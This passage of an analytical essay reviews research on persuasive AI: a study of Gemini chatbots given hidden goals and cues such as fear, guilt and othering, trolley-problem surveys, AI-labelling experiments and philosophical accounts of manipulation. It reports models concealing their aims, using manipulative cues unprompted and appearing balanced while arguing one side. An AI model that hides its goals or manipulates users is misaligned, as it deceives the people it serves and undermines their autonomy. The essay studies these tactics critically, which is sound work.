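The researchers ran three studies in each of the UK, the US and India, one each on policy, finance and health. In the policy studies, people considered a proposal from their own country, such as police use of live facial recognition or a reform of Indian farm subsidies. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which was more effective but had more drawbacks.

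Everyone first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups and gave each group material favouring one side:

1. The control group read six flip cards. In the policy studies, all six argued for the same side. In the other two, three cards praised the favoured option and three criticised the alternative.
2. The second group talked to a model with a hidden goal, which was to win them over to the assigned side.
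3. The third group talked to a model with the same hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a person who started out neutral or on the assigned side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. They counted a belief as flipped if a person who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. The measure of flipped beliefs is blunt, because a move from 51 to 49 counts but a move from 90 to 55 does not.

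The study also measured two kinds of behaviour. One was whether people made a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to consult a financial or health adviser. The other was whether they committed money. They could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake it on their investment plan or exchange it for a trial of a supplement.

### Where the model beat the cards

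The researchers reported odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the finance studies, the model with cues strengthened the beliefs of 316 people and failed to strengthen those of 328, so the odds were 0.96. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 99 people and failed to strengthen those of 489, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 4.76, although the share of people whose beliefs were strengthened was only about three times as high with the model (49 percent) as with the cards (17 percent).

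In this table, 1 means that the model did as well as the cards, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from them.

| Outcome | Policy: goal only | Policy: goal and cues | Finance: goal only | Finance: goal and cues | Health: goal only | Health: goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.39* | 1.46* | 3.53* | 4.76* | 0.73* | 1.04 |
| Belief flipped | 1.83* | 2.10* | 3.05* | 3.44* | 0.79 | 1.42* |
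| Commitment in principle | 1.25* | 1.34* | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Money | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.52* | 1.02 | 1.16 |

On policy, both versions of the model were more effective than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign a petition. Among people who started on the other side, 49 percent switched sides after talking to the model with cues, 46 percent after talking to the one with only a goal, and 31 percent after reading the cards. The effect on donations was not significant.

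In finance, both versions changed beliefs much more than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake their bonus. They did not significantly increase requests to see an adviser.

The health results were much weaker. The model with only a goal strengthened the beliefs of 50 percent of people, compared with 58 percent for the cards, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.041). The researchers suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions, which would make the conversation dull. People did find the health chatbot repetitive, and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the policy chatbot. It may also have had little to say, because a model can draw on plenty of information about stock-market funds but none about a newly invented supplement.

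### What the instruction to manipulate added

Telling the model to use manipulative cues made no significant difference in nine of the twelve comparisons between its two versions. The other three comparisons all concerned beliefs. In finance, the instruction increased the share of people whose beliefs grew stronger from 42 to 49 percent. In health, it increased that share from 50 to 59 percent, and the share whose beliefs flipped rose from 41 to 55 percent.

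The health results don't establish that the cues worked, because the instruction to use them changed other things as well. People rated the health chatbot with cues as more knowledgeable (3.3 versus 2.8) and more helpful (3.2 versus 2.7) than the one without. The longer instructions may simply have made a dull chatbot more engaging. Counting the cues in the health conversations would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations because they hadn't validated their counting method elsewhere.

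In those conversations, the model with explicit instructions used at least one of the eight cues in 30.3 percent of its responses. The model with only a goal did so in 8.8 percent, so a model can use manipulative cues without being told to. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt. Despite the difference in cue use, the two versions did about equally well on all four policy outcomes.

The test could have missed a small benefit from the cues. Flipped beliefs rose by 3 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 9. Still, tripling the number of cues clearly did not triple the number of people persuaded.

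One likely reason is that most responses in both groups contained no cue, so ordinary arguments probably accounted for much of the persuasion. This would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that asking a model for facts and evidence worked better than a general instruction to be persuasive.

The eight cues also differed in how they related to success, which a single total would hide. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. People were more likely to change their beliefs where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on their sources of information.

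These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model may use guilt appeals because a person has already refused twice, so the guilt could be a result of the failing conversation rather than its cause. Someone who already distrusts the news may also lead the model to criticise it. The researchers left out cues that appeared too rarely, did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. To learn whether guilt backfires, they would have to assign it at random, as De Freitas and colleagues did with Jessie's replies.

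Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier test with a similar result. In this study of 610 people in the UK, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two did not differ significantly in how well they changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The study was much smaller, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

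### Regulating by a list of cues

A regulator could limit the share of responses that contain any of the eight cues. In the policy studies, the model with explicit instructions would have exceeded a 10 percent limit, while the model with only a hidden goal would have met it despite persuading about as many people. A company could also comply by removing appeals to guilt and fear, which would make its model more persuasive if the correlations reflect real effects.

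The list also leaves out much of the 2024 taxonomy, including flattery, false expertise and cherry-picked facts. A chatbot could support its case with 25 false statistics without a single violation. This gap is serious because the methods that made models more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' study also made them less accurate.

A list is more useful against process harm. If it is wrong to make people feel guilty to sell them a supplement, it is wrong even when they don't buy it, so counting attempts is the right measurement. Google DeepMind instead relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model has reached its internal threshold for dangerous manipulation, because the threshold concerns a model's ability to cause severe harm. A model that tries to frighten every user but persuades none would stay below the threshold by that standard.

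Neither measure detects the hidden goal that both versions shared. People who discussed policy with the model rated it 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective when it had only the hidden goal, and 3.5 when it also had instructions to manipulate. Both scores are above the midpoint, although the model argued for one side throughout. A rule requiring companies to disclose such goals would apply to both versions, whatever cues they used.

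### Were the cards a fair comparison?

The flip cards are a reasonable control for testing whether a chatbot persuades better than a leaflet. But the odds ratios depend as much on the cards as on the chatbot, and the cards varied a lot in how well they worked.

| Share whose belief grew stronger | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| Model with goal and cues | 56% | 49% | 59% |

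By this measure, the model with cues did at least as well in health as in the other two subjects, and its odds ratio was close to 1 because the health cards were so effective. In announcing the research, King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, wrote that the AI was least effective on health topics. That is true relative to the cards. (The raw shares are not perfectly comparable either, since moving imaginary money is different from changing an opinion.)

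The health cards showed what were presented as reviews from a focus group, such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the finance cards gave the views of analysts. The researchers acknowledge that the reviews may have been more appealing. They had also invented the reviews, so the health control itself used false social proof, which might well count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

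More importantly, the study had no group that talked to Gemini when it had no hidden goal. The researchers suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investments. In the ELM's terms, the chatbot may have increased their ability to think about the choice, and a neutral chatbot might have done so too. The researchers did test a model instructed only to help the user decide, but they used simulated users and did not measure its effect on real people. That model used manipulative cues in 1.9 percent of its responses.

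### How reliable is the judge?

A language model counted the cues. It was right 95 percent of the time on clear examples labelled by experts. It probably also rarely flags ordinary responses by mistake, since the rate for the neutral model was only 1.9 percent.

Borderline cases were much harder to classify. The researchers collected responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and asked lay raters to label them using the written definitions. The current judge agreed with these labels only 57 percent of the time, and the raters found the cue in 70 percent of the responses it flagged. Experts then labelled a small sample. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below 0 with the lay raters.

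The researchers are somewhat reassured that the experts sided with the judge more than with the lay raters, but 0.15 is very low. An error rate that affects both versions of the model equally would not explain a gap as large as 30.3 versus 8.8 percent. But it would matter a great deal to a company facing a fine because 11 percent of its responses were flagged and the limit was 10 percent.

In the simulated conversations, the judge found cues in 64.5 percent of responses from the model with explicit instructions and 22.3 percent from the model with only a goal, more than twice the rates with real people. A regulator who tested chatbots only on simulated users could therefore overestimate how often they manipulate.

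### Countries

People in India differed significantly from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while people in the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit themselves or spend money. The researchers conclude that manipulation results from one country may not apply in another.

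That is a sensible precaution, but these tests do not establish it, because they pooled people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions in general, the same difference would appear without any manipulation. The policies also varied by country. A better test would compare how far the model outperformed the cards in each country.

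### Small sums and single conversations

The stakes were low. In the policy studies, people could give away a bonus of 3 dollars or 3 pounds, and in the finance studies they could stake 1 dollar or 1 pound. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, so no one could lose their savings or damage their health. This was ethically necessary, but people may be easier to sway when they are risking a dollar than when they are risking their pension.

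The money measure in finance is also a poor guide to obedience. People staked the bonus on their own final plan, whether or not it followed the model's advice. The stake could double, stay the same or halve. If those results were equally likely, a dollar would return about $1.17 on average, so accepting the bet could be sensible.

A learner's situation differs in other ways. Someone who uses a language tutor or a quit-smoking coach has usually chosen a goal, talks to the agent repeatedly and may come to trust it. The experiment was a single text conversation, with no persuasion profile and no check on whether the changes lasted. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, which researchers can't observe in one conversation. Guilt might work better from a tutor a child has known for a year, but it might also wear off, as Duolingo's reminders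 did.

King likewise cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour in the real world. The company plans to study conversations about deeply held beliefs, along with audio, video and models that can act for the user.

Other models might also respond differently to an instruction to manipulate. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused to argue for harmful positions, while GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted it less than 10 percent of the time. Supplements are a much milder subject, so those models might not refuse to promote them. But a model that did refuse would produce fewer cues even if it were capable of being very persuasive.

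## Does it matter that the persuader is a machine? The trolley experiments

Hiding goals, inducing guilt and inventing statistics would be just as objectionable in a human salesperson. Any moral problem unique to persuasion agents must therefore come from their being machines. Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014), in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, tested whether people judge machine persuaders differently. They asked students to judge messages from a human or a machine in a life-or-death emergency.

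### Persuading Alex

The emergency is a trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the bystander version, someone can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man onto the track. The catastrophe version also requires pushing the man, but the train is carrying a virus toward a bomb, and the explosion would start an epidemic that kills half the world.

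In the study, the person who has to act is called Alex, and a voice over an intercom tells Alex what to do. The voice belongs either to a stationmaster or to an intelligent surveillance system. It uses one of four strategies, which in the footbridge version are:

- argument: push the man, who will die, but his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five;
- positive emotion: the same argument, plus a promise that Alex will be a hero;
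- negative emotion: the same argument, plus a warning that Alex will feel guilty for life if the five die;
- lie: the man's weight will trigger an electronic system that stops the trolley, and he can't die from this height.

The 124 participants were psychology students in northern Italy. Each judged all twelve combinations of scenario and strategy, with either a human persuader in every case or a machine in every case. They answered yes or no to whether it was morally acceptable to use these words, given that the persuader wanted to save five people and knew that one would die. The researchers told them to set aside any doubts about realism, as if watching a fantasy film.

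The students accepted 43 percent of the messages overall. They accepted 57 percent of the messages that used argument, 55 percent of those that used lies, 37 percent of those that used positive emotion and 24 percent of those that used negative emotion. They accepted 35 percent of the messages about the footbridge version, 47 percent for the bystander version and 46 percent for the catastrophe version.

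Both emotional messages contain the full honest argument, so it was the added sentence about guilt that lowered approval by 33 points. Replacing the truth with a lie lowered it by only two. Most students rejected the use of guilt even when five lives were at stake, which seems to count against designers who use it to get pupils to study. But the students may have objected to pressuring Alex into killing someone, which is very different from pressuring a child to learn about osmosis.

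Whether the persuader was the stationmaster or the surveillance system made no significant difference. Overall approval rates were about five percentage points apart, but with about 62 students per group, the experiment could have missed a modest real difference. Each student saw only one persuader, so none were asked to judge whether the same words were worse coming from a machine.

### Rejecting machine persuasion in general

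Stock and colleagues also describe a second study, with 237 Americans recruited online. Its results confirmed most of the earlier findings about scenarios and strategies, including the tolerance of lies, and the answers did not depend on age or gender. When asked about persuasion by machines in general, 81 percent of participants agreed that it was morally unacceptable.

This general view did not predict how they judged the specific messages. When the researchers grouped participants by their answers, only a third had a strongly negative attitude to persuasion across the cases. Another 38 percent were neutral about persuasion and fairly tolerant of lies, and 29 percent were very positive about persuasion and preferred plain argument.

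The participants assessed imaginary systems in an imaginary emergency, so Stock and colleagues go too far when they call the general attitude a prejudice that has no role in how people assess real persuasive systems. Only about 45 of the 237 participants lacked the negative attitude, which is a small group for detecting whether attitudes matter. People might also object to "persuasion" by humans if asked in the abstract, since the word suggests salespeople more than teachers. The comparison between human and machine persuaders comes only from the Italian study.

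### Why people might tolerate a lie

Stock and colleagues attribute people's tolerance of lies to liability, meaning who has to answer for the outcome. In an ordinary trolley problem, the person who decides also acts. In the earlier surveys that Guerini and colleagues cite, 77 to 90 percent of people accepted diverting the trolley and 10 to 27 percent accepted pushing the man. The gap was at least 50 points, compared with only 12 for persuading Alex.

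On this account, a persuader who gives an honest argument doesn't bear full responsibility for the death, because Alex still has to choose to cause it. People are therefore uneasy about persuasion even when they would approve of the act. A liar bears full responsibility, because Alex doesn't know that anyone will die.

The explanation fits the results, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing them. If a lie is tolerable because the liar will answer for it, a machine's lie should be less tolerable, since nobody can punish a surveillance system. But the students accepted the machine's lies about as often as the human's. Guerini and colleagues suggest that people may judge the words more than the speaker, or may hold machines to the same obligations as humans.

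A simpler explanation is that people may approve of the lie because it spares Alex from knowingly killing someone. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing a lie that leaves Alex aware that the man will die, such as exaggerating how many people are on the track. If liability is what matters, approval should stay high when the liar openly accepts the blame, but it should fall if people mainly want to spare Alex.

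Guerini and colleagues also suggest that a persuasive system could target people who score high on moral acceptance of persuasion. This would be a persuasion profile of what each person will tolerate. But someone who approves of lying to Alex to save five lives has not agreed to be lied to by an exercise app.

### Acceptable and effective are different things

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) later cited these studies in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* when they wrote that argument and lying "work better" than emotional strategies. This is a mistake, because the studies measured whether people approved of the messages, not whether the messages would persuade anybody, and Alex is a fictional character. Shen also builds persuasive systems, having devised the planner in the Persuasive Teachable Agent.

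A persuasion tactic can easily work even when people disapprove of it. Jessie's begging, for example, kept people chatting, though readers disliked it. A designer who relied on Yu and colleagues' summary could conclude that lying persuades people effectively, but the trolley studies don't support that conclusion.

Other experiments do test whether a message's effect changes with who readers are told wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose about one point less with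 the AI label than with the human label, and 0.1 points more than with no label, but neither difference was significant. Older readers, however, were persuaded less when the message was labeled as written by AI than when it was labeled as written by a human.

Conversations gave a similar result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. The chatbot reduced belief equally well whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an "expert". Some people in the expert group guessed that it was an AI, but excluding them did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people, and add that few humans could produce so many on demand.

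Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) reported a clear exception in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Their chatbot debated COVID-19 conspiracy theories with participants. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points among people who knew it was an AI and by about 13 among people who thought it was a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would feel less threatened by a machine. But participants rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom.

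Part of that gap may arise because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade, and the researchers kept them in the AI group. If the effect is real, though, it matters for coaches like Sam, because people may care more about who is talking to them when the subject is health. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people have become warier of chatbots in general.

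The most informative test is *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that used the most persuasive prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Opinions moved 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. They moved 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

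The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 percent in every group said so afterwards, including those who had seen no label. The instructions did give them new information, although we can't tell from the study whether they reacted to the goal, the method or the order to hide it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar result. When researchers led people to see a model as politically biased, they rated it as less persuasive and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again.

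On political topics, the persuader's aims seem to affect people more than whether it is a machine. A label identifying the machine may still be worth requiring even if it doesn't change opinions, because a lonely person, for example, may want to know whether they are talking to a human.

### What people accept from AI

Surveys of acceptability cover more ordinary uses than runaway trolleys. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, had 589 Americans rate a selection of 100 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). These are the ones closest to the work of a persuasion agent:

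| Use of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 |
| Deciding on a person's development goals and learning priorities | 4.22 |
| A robot giving lectures instead of a human teacher | 3.72 |
| Grading students' work without human review | 3.23 |
| Deciding whom a person should vote for | 2.11 |

Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together predicted 91 percent of the variation in average ratings across the 100 uses. Only 8 percent of raters called the robot lecturer dishonest, but 58 percent called it unnatural. Raters might have answered differently about a robot that pretended to be sad, but none of the 100 uses describes a tutor that tries to influence a pupil's feelings.

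Recent polls are mostly more negative. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 73 percent of American adults said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people vote, and 8 percent said they should. Fifty-five percent thought letting children use AI tools was a bad idea, and 16 percent thought it was a good one. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 75 percent accept AI for brainstorming and early drafts of advertisements if the business discloses it, but 62 percent reject AI-made people or voices in advertisements even with disclosure.

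According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 77 percent of adults want schools to disclose when AI evaluates students. Respondents were probably thinking of grades, but a learner model that scores a pupil's motivation every few seconds also evaluates the pupil. The pupils in Virtual Singapura could not see their evaluations.

The trolley studies are a reason for caution about all these figures. People who reject machine persuasion in the abstract may accept a particular message when they see it. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that the preferences people report in surveys of moral dilemmas often differ from what they do.

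### What a survey can show about right and wrong

A survey can show which tactics people will resent and alert designers to a consideration they have missed. It can also help when the question is partly about consent. If most users of a snacking coach say they would hate to be shamed, its designers can't assume that users have consented to shaming.

But approval doesn't make a tactic right. If 55 percent of students accept a lie, the other 45 percent may still have the better argument. The students were also judging on Alex's behalf, and people may be more accepting of a lie told to a stranger than of one told to them. A majority can also approve of a tactic that mostly harms a minority.

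Persuasion can shape people's moral opinions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One reasoned from strict moral rules and the other from the greatest overall benefit. People's judgements shifted toward their chatbot's principles, leaving the two groups nearly a standard deviation apart. Two weeks later, the gap was still between half and three quarters of a standard deviation. So when a company defends its tactics by citing public approval, its own chatbots may have helped produce that approval.

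### Could a machine still be different?

The strongest arguments for a moral difference between machine and human persuaders concern what machines can do that humans usually can't, and what machines lack that humans usually have. These arguments do not depend on surveys.

The most obvious difference is scale. A stationmaster shouts at one person, Alex, while a chatbot can push millions of people in the same direction on the same evening. Lyu and colleagues warn that even modest shifts could add up across a population. However, newspapers and television have long reached millions, and a large audience makes good advice more valuable as well as bad advice more harmful. Chatbots are new in that they reach millions through private conversations. Rivals can answer a television advertisement because they can see it, but nobody outside the company sees a million separate chats.

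Software is also persistent. A human coach who has heard "no" three times gets tired or embarrassed, which protects the learner from more pressure. On the other hand, patience is a virtue in a teacher, and a program is easier to limit than a person. If a program has a rule to give up after three attempts, it won't break the rule out of frustration, as a person might.

Stored knowledge of the person gives a machine another advantage. *Annie, Are You Okay? (2026)* reports that people's rankings of the options moved toward an AI's view even though they noticed it using personal context. People usually welcome a good doctor or an old friend knowing far more about them than most persuasion profiles contain. But a profile may be for sale, unlike a doctor's knowledge, so users need some control over it. The paper recommends letting them inspect, remove or counter the personalisation.

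A human persuader normally has something to lose as well. A woman who urges her brother to stop smoking risks a quarrel, and he may change her mind instead. The chatbot has no friendship to lose. The best reply is that a persuader with nothing at stake may be more trustworthy. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents? (2026)* found that people preferred AI that monitors compliance with moral standards to AI that makes moral decisions, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motives. This reply works for a program run by a disinterested body. A companion app has no motives of its own either, but its owner earns money when users stay.

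Simulated feeling raises a different problem. The water molecule cries because a score has fallen below a baseline, so its tears aren't evidence that something is wrong, as a friend's usually are. But people cry at films without being wronged, and most secondary school pupils know that water molecules aren't sad. Human salespeople fake feelings too. Simulated feeling is therefore most objectionable when the user takes it seriously, as some participants did when they tried to reassure Jessie.

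Finally, when a language model frightens a patient, it may be unclear who is responsible, because no person wrote the sentence. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander argued in 1999 that a computer can't form intentions, so the people who make and buy it are responsible for its persuasion, while the person it persuades remains responsible for their own choice. This still seems right, since companies already answer for sales staff who speak without a script, and a company that sets a chatbot's goal, tests it and profits from it has at least as much control. In practice, responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved, such as the one that trained the model and the one that wrote the prompt.

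Several of these arguments show that a bad tactic can do more damage, or be harder to notice and resist, when software uses it. That is a reason to hold software to stricter rules than a salesperson, even if the underlying wrong is the same. But none of the arguments shows that an acceptable message becomes wrong because a machine sends it.

### The golden rule and the Belmont principles

Under Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's "golden rule," designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. The reasoning draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's own place in it. Designers who didn't know whether they would be writing Jessie's replies or receiving them would have good reason to leave out the begging.

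As worded, the rule covers what people are persuaded of but not how. A designer who would be happy to be persuaded to learn Spanish could satisfy it with an app that relies on guilt, so the rule needs to cover methods too. Designers also differ from many of their users. A designer who enjoys being shouted at by a fitness instructor may consent to things that would make a shy twelve-year-old miserable. The Rawlsian version handles this better because the designer has to imagine being the twelve-year-old.

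Their separate principle that persuasive technology must not misinform people would rule out the surveillance system's lie. They reasoned that people expect some dishonesty from other humans and can sometimes detect it, but don't expect it from computers. This reasoning was more convincing in 1999 than it is today, because chatbots are now known for inventing facts.

Yu and colleagues point to another source, the Belmont Report, an American document from the 1970s on the ethics of research with human subjects. They describe its principles as a suggested starting point for AI that tries to influence behaviour, and summarise them as three requirements:

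- the technology should not violate people's personal autonomy;
- its benefits should outweigh its risks;
- it should distribute the benefits and risks fairly among users.

The comparison with research is apt because an agent that sends a second-best message to see what happens is experimenting on its user. The fairness requirement also covers a problem that the golden rule does not. A coach can neglect the smokers who are struggling most even if its designers would be happy to receive every message it sends.

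The requirements are hard to apply without more detail. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring benefits and risks is an open problem, and a designer can't determine from "autonomy" alone whether a sad face is allowed. In medical and psychological research, the principles work partly because researchers must normally obtain informed consent and have a committee review the study before it starts. Yu and colleagues do not propose an equivalent committee for a company that tests its reminders on millions of learners.

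## When a chosen cue is manipulation: the crying molecule judged by rival accounts

Suppose a pupil of about thirteen is playing VS Saga in a science lesson. She puts off the diffusion experiment and goes to chat with the rabbit. Her motivation score drops, and the water molecule starts to cry. She feels bad, goes back and teaches the molecule about osmosis. Nobody has told her about the score. The designers want her to learn science, and they gain nothing if she plays longer.

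Whether this is manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Most of them place it somewhere apart from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, sorts most accounts into three groups: manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. (Noggle is also the author of one of the main trickery accounts.)

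The encyclopedia also treats which influences are manipulative and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions. In everyday speech "manipulation" is an accusation, but some philosophers use the word neutrally. So even if the tears are manipulation, the designers have not necessarily wronged the pupil.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. The person is unaware of the influence, or can't easily notice it because the influencer has undermined a usually reliable assumption. The influencer must also intend to hide it.

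The learner can see the molecule's tears but not the score behind them. Susser and colleagues don't require people to know every mechanism that affects them. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can guess roughly who put it there and why, so the warning is not a hidden influence. It would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print it so that people would drink instead of smoking.

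The answer therefore depends on what the pupil can safely assume. If she takes the molecule for a character that keeps the class on task, she is right, and the tears are not manipulation. If she thinks it is crying about the dying banana plant, as a character in a film might, she is wrong about the cause. That mistake would make the tears manipulation only if the designers intended it, and leaving a score off the screen is weak evidence that they did. On this account, the tears are probably not manipulation.

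The usual counterexample is an open guilt trip. In a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, but her father keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. The influence is obvious, yet most people would call it manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that the influencer has coerced someone in Janice's position if she can't resist, and has otherwise persuaded her with bad reasons. The reply is consistent, but "coercion" is an odd word for what an anxious father does, and "bad reasons" doesn't describe what people resent about guilt trips.

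Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds that on this account an act stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. If two classmates saw the same tears and one saw through them, only the other would have been manipulated. Klenk worries that governments would then teach people to spot manipulation instead of restraining the manipulators. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation has to succeed, but they partly answer this worry by focusing on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A practice can fit that definition even if one pupil sees through it.

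### Bypassing or subverting reason

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) says the dominant view is that manipulators bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. These include the ability to revise beliefs, weigh options and act on the result. Gorin offers a counterexample to each of several versions of this view, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| What the manipulator does to reason | Gorin's counterexample | Are the tears manipulation? |
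|---|---|---|
| Bypasses it entirely | A sceptical politician quotes Scripture to religious voters, who must reason about what they hear | No, because the pupil sees the tears and decides what to do |
| Creates a state of mind that disrupts it | A doctor puts a patient off a treatment by saying that 10 percent die, not that 90 percent survive | Only if she is too upset to think |
| Stops it from serving the person's own aims | A doctor uses the same framing trick to help a severely depressed patient follow the patient's own considered judgement | It depends on what she wanted from the lesson |
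| Stops it from leading to what the person has good reason to do | A candidate who cares only about the climate wins votes by arguing well for other popular policies | No, if the lesson is worth doing |

Another of Gorin's cases challenges even the broadest version. Someone gives a friend two months of excellent advice, purely so that the friend will later believe a huge lie, but has to leave the country before telling it. The friend would feel manipulated if they discovered the plan, even though the advice was sound. A game could similarly have its molecule explain osmosis well only so that pupils would trust it when it recommended something to buy.

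A more recent version, by Massimo Renzo, may work better. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The tears look more like manipulation on this version, since the pupil has good reasons to learn about osmosis but goes back because she has made somebody cry. If the designers intended that, they manipulated her even though the lesson is good for her.

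The difficulty with Renzo's version is that children often do the right thing for the wrong reason, such as reading a book to earn a sticker. Anyone who accepts this version must either explain why stickers are different or conclude that much of schooling is manipulative.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Whether an act is manipulative depends on the influencer's own view of these ideals, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it to be false.

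The same technique can therefore be manipulative in one case and not in another. Describing starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is not manipulation. But if Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn, he is manipulating her, because he wants her to give his preference more weight than he knows it deserves.

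The molecule's tears resemble both cases. The designers sincerely think that osmosis deserves more of the pupil's attention than the rabbit does, and the tears direct her attention to it. But the starving children are real, whereas nobody in the game has suffered. The same animation could be manipulative or not, depending on what the designers want the pupil to feel. It is manipulation if they want her to feel guilty, because they know that her guilt would be unfounded, but not if they want only the sympathy that readers feel for characters in a novel.

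Two cases from Susser and colleagues show how Noggle's account differs from theirs. In one, friends openly display fine martinis to someone they know shouldn't drink. In the other, friends secretly arrange for that person to come across accurate articles about the calories in alcohol. Susser and colleagues consider the articles manipulative, because the friends conceal their influence, but not the martinis. Noggle's definition implies the reverse, because the articles supply true and relevant beliefs, while the martinis lead the person astray by creating a desire that conflicts with their better judgement.

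The hardest cases for Noggle's account involve sincerity. Noggle accepts that a child who sulks because they sincerely believe everyone owes them attention is not manipulating anybody. By the same reasoning, designers who sincerely believed that pupils should feel guilty about neglecting a cartoon would not be manipulating them. Noggle replies that such people may be doing wrong in some other way. That is true, but the account still clears them of manipulation entirely, however foolish their belief.

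Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator steers people toward something good for them. This objection only partly succeeds, because Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind the influencer tries to produce, not by the act that follows. Under this definition, making a pupil feel guilty on false grounds would count as manipulation even if she benefited from the lesson.

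### Pressure

The molecule's tears also make it unpleasant to walk away. In an early account by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986), a patient takes a drug to stay on good terms with a doctor, who has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient has been neither convinced nor forced. Faden and colleagues call this kind of pressure manipulation. Most philosophers who agree claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation, so they can accept that trickery is another.

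One burst of tears exerts very little pressure. It would be heavier if the molecule cried every time the pupil paused.

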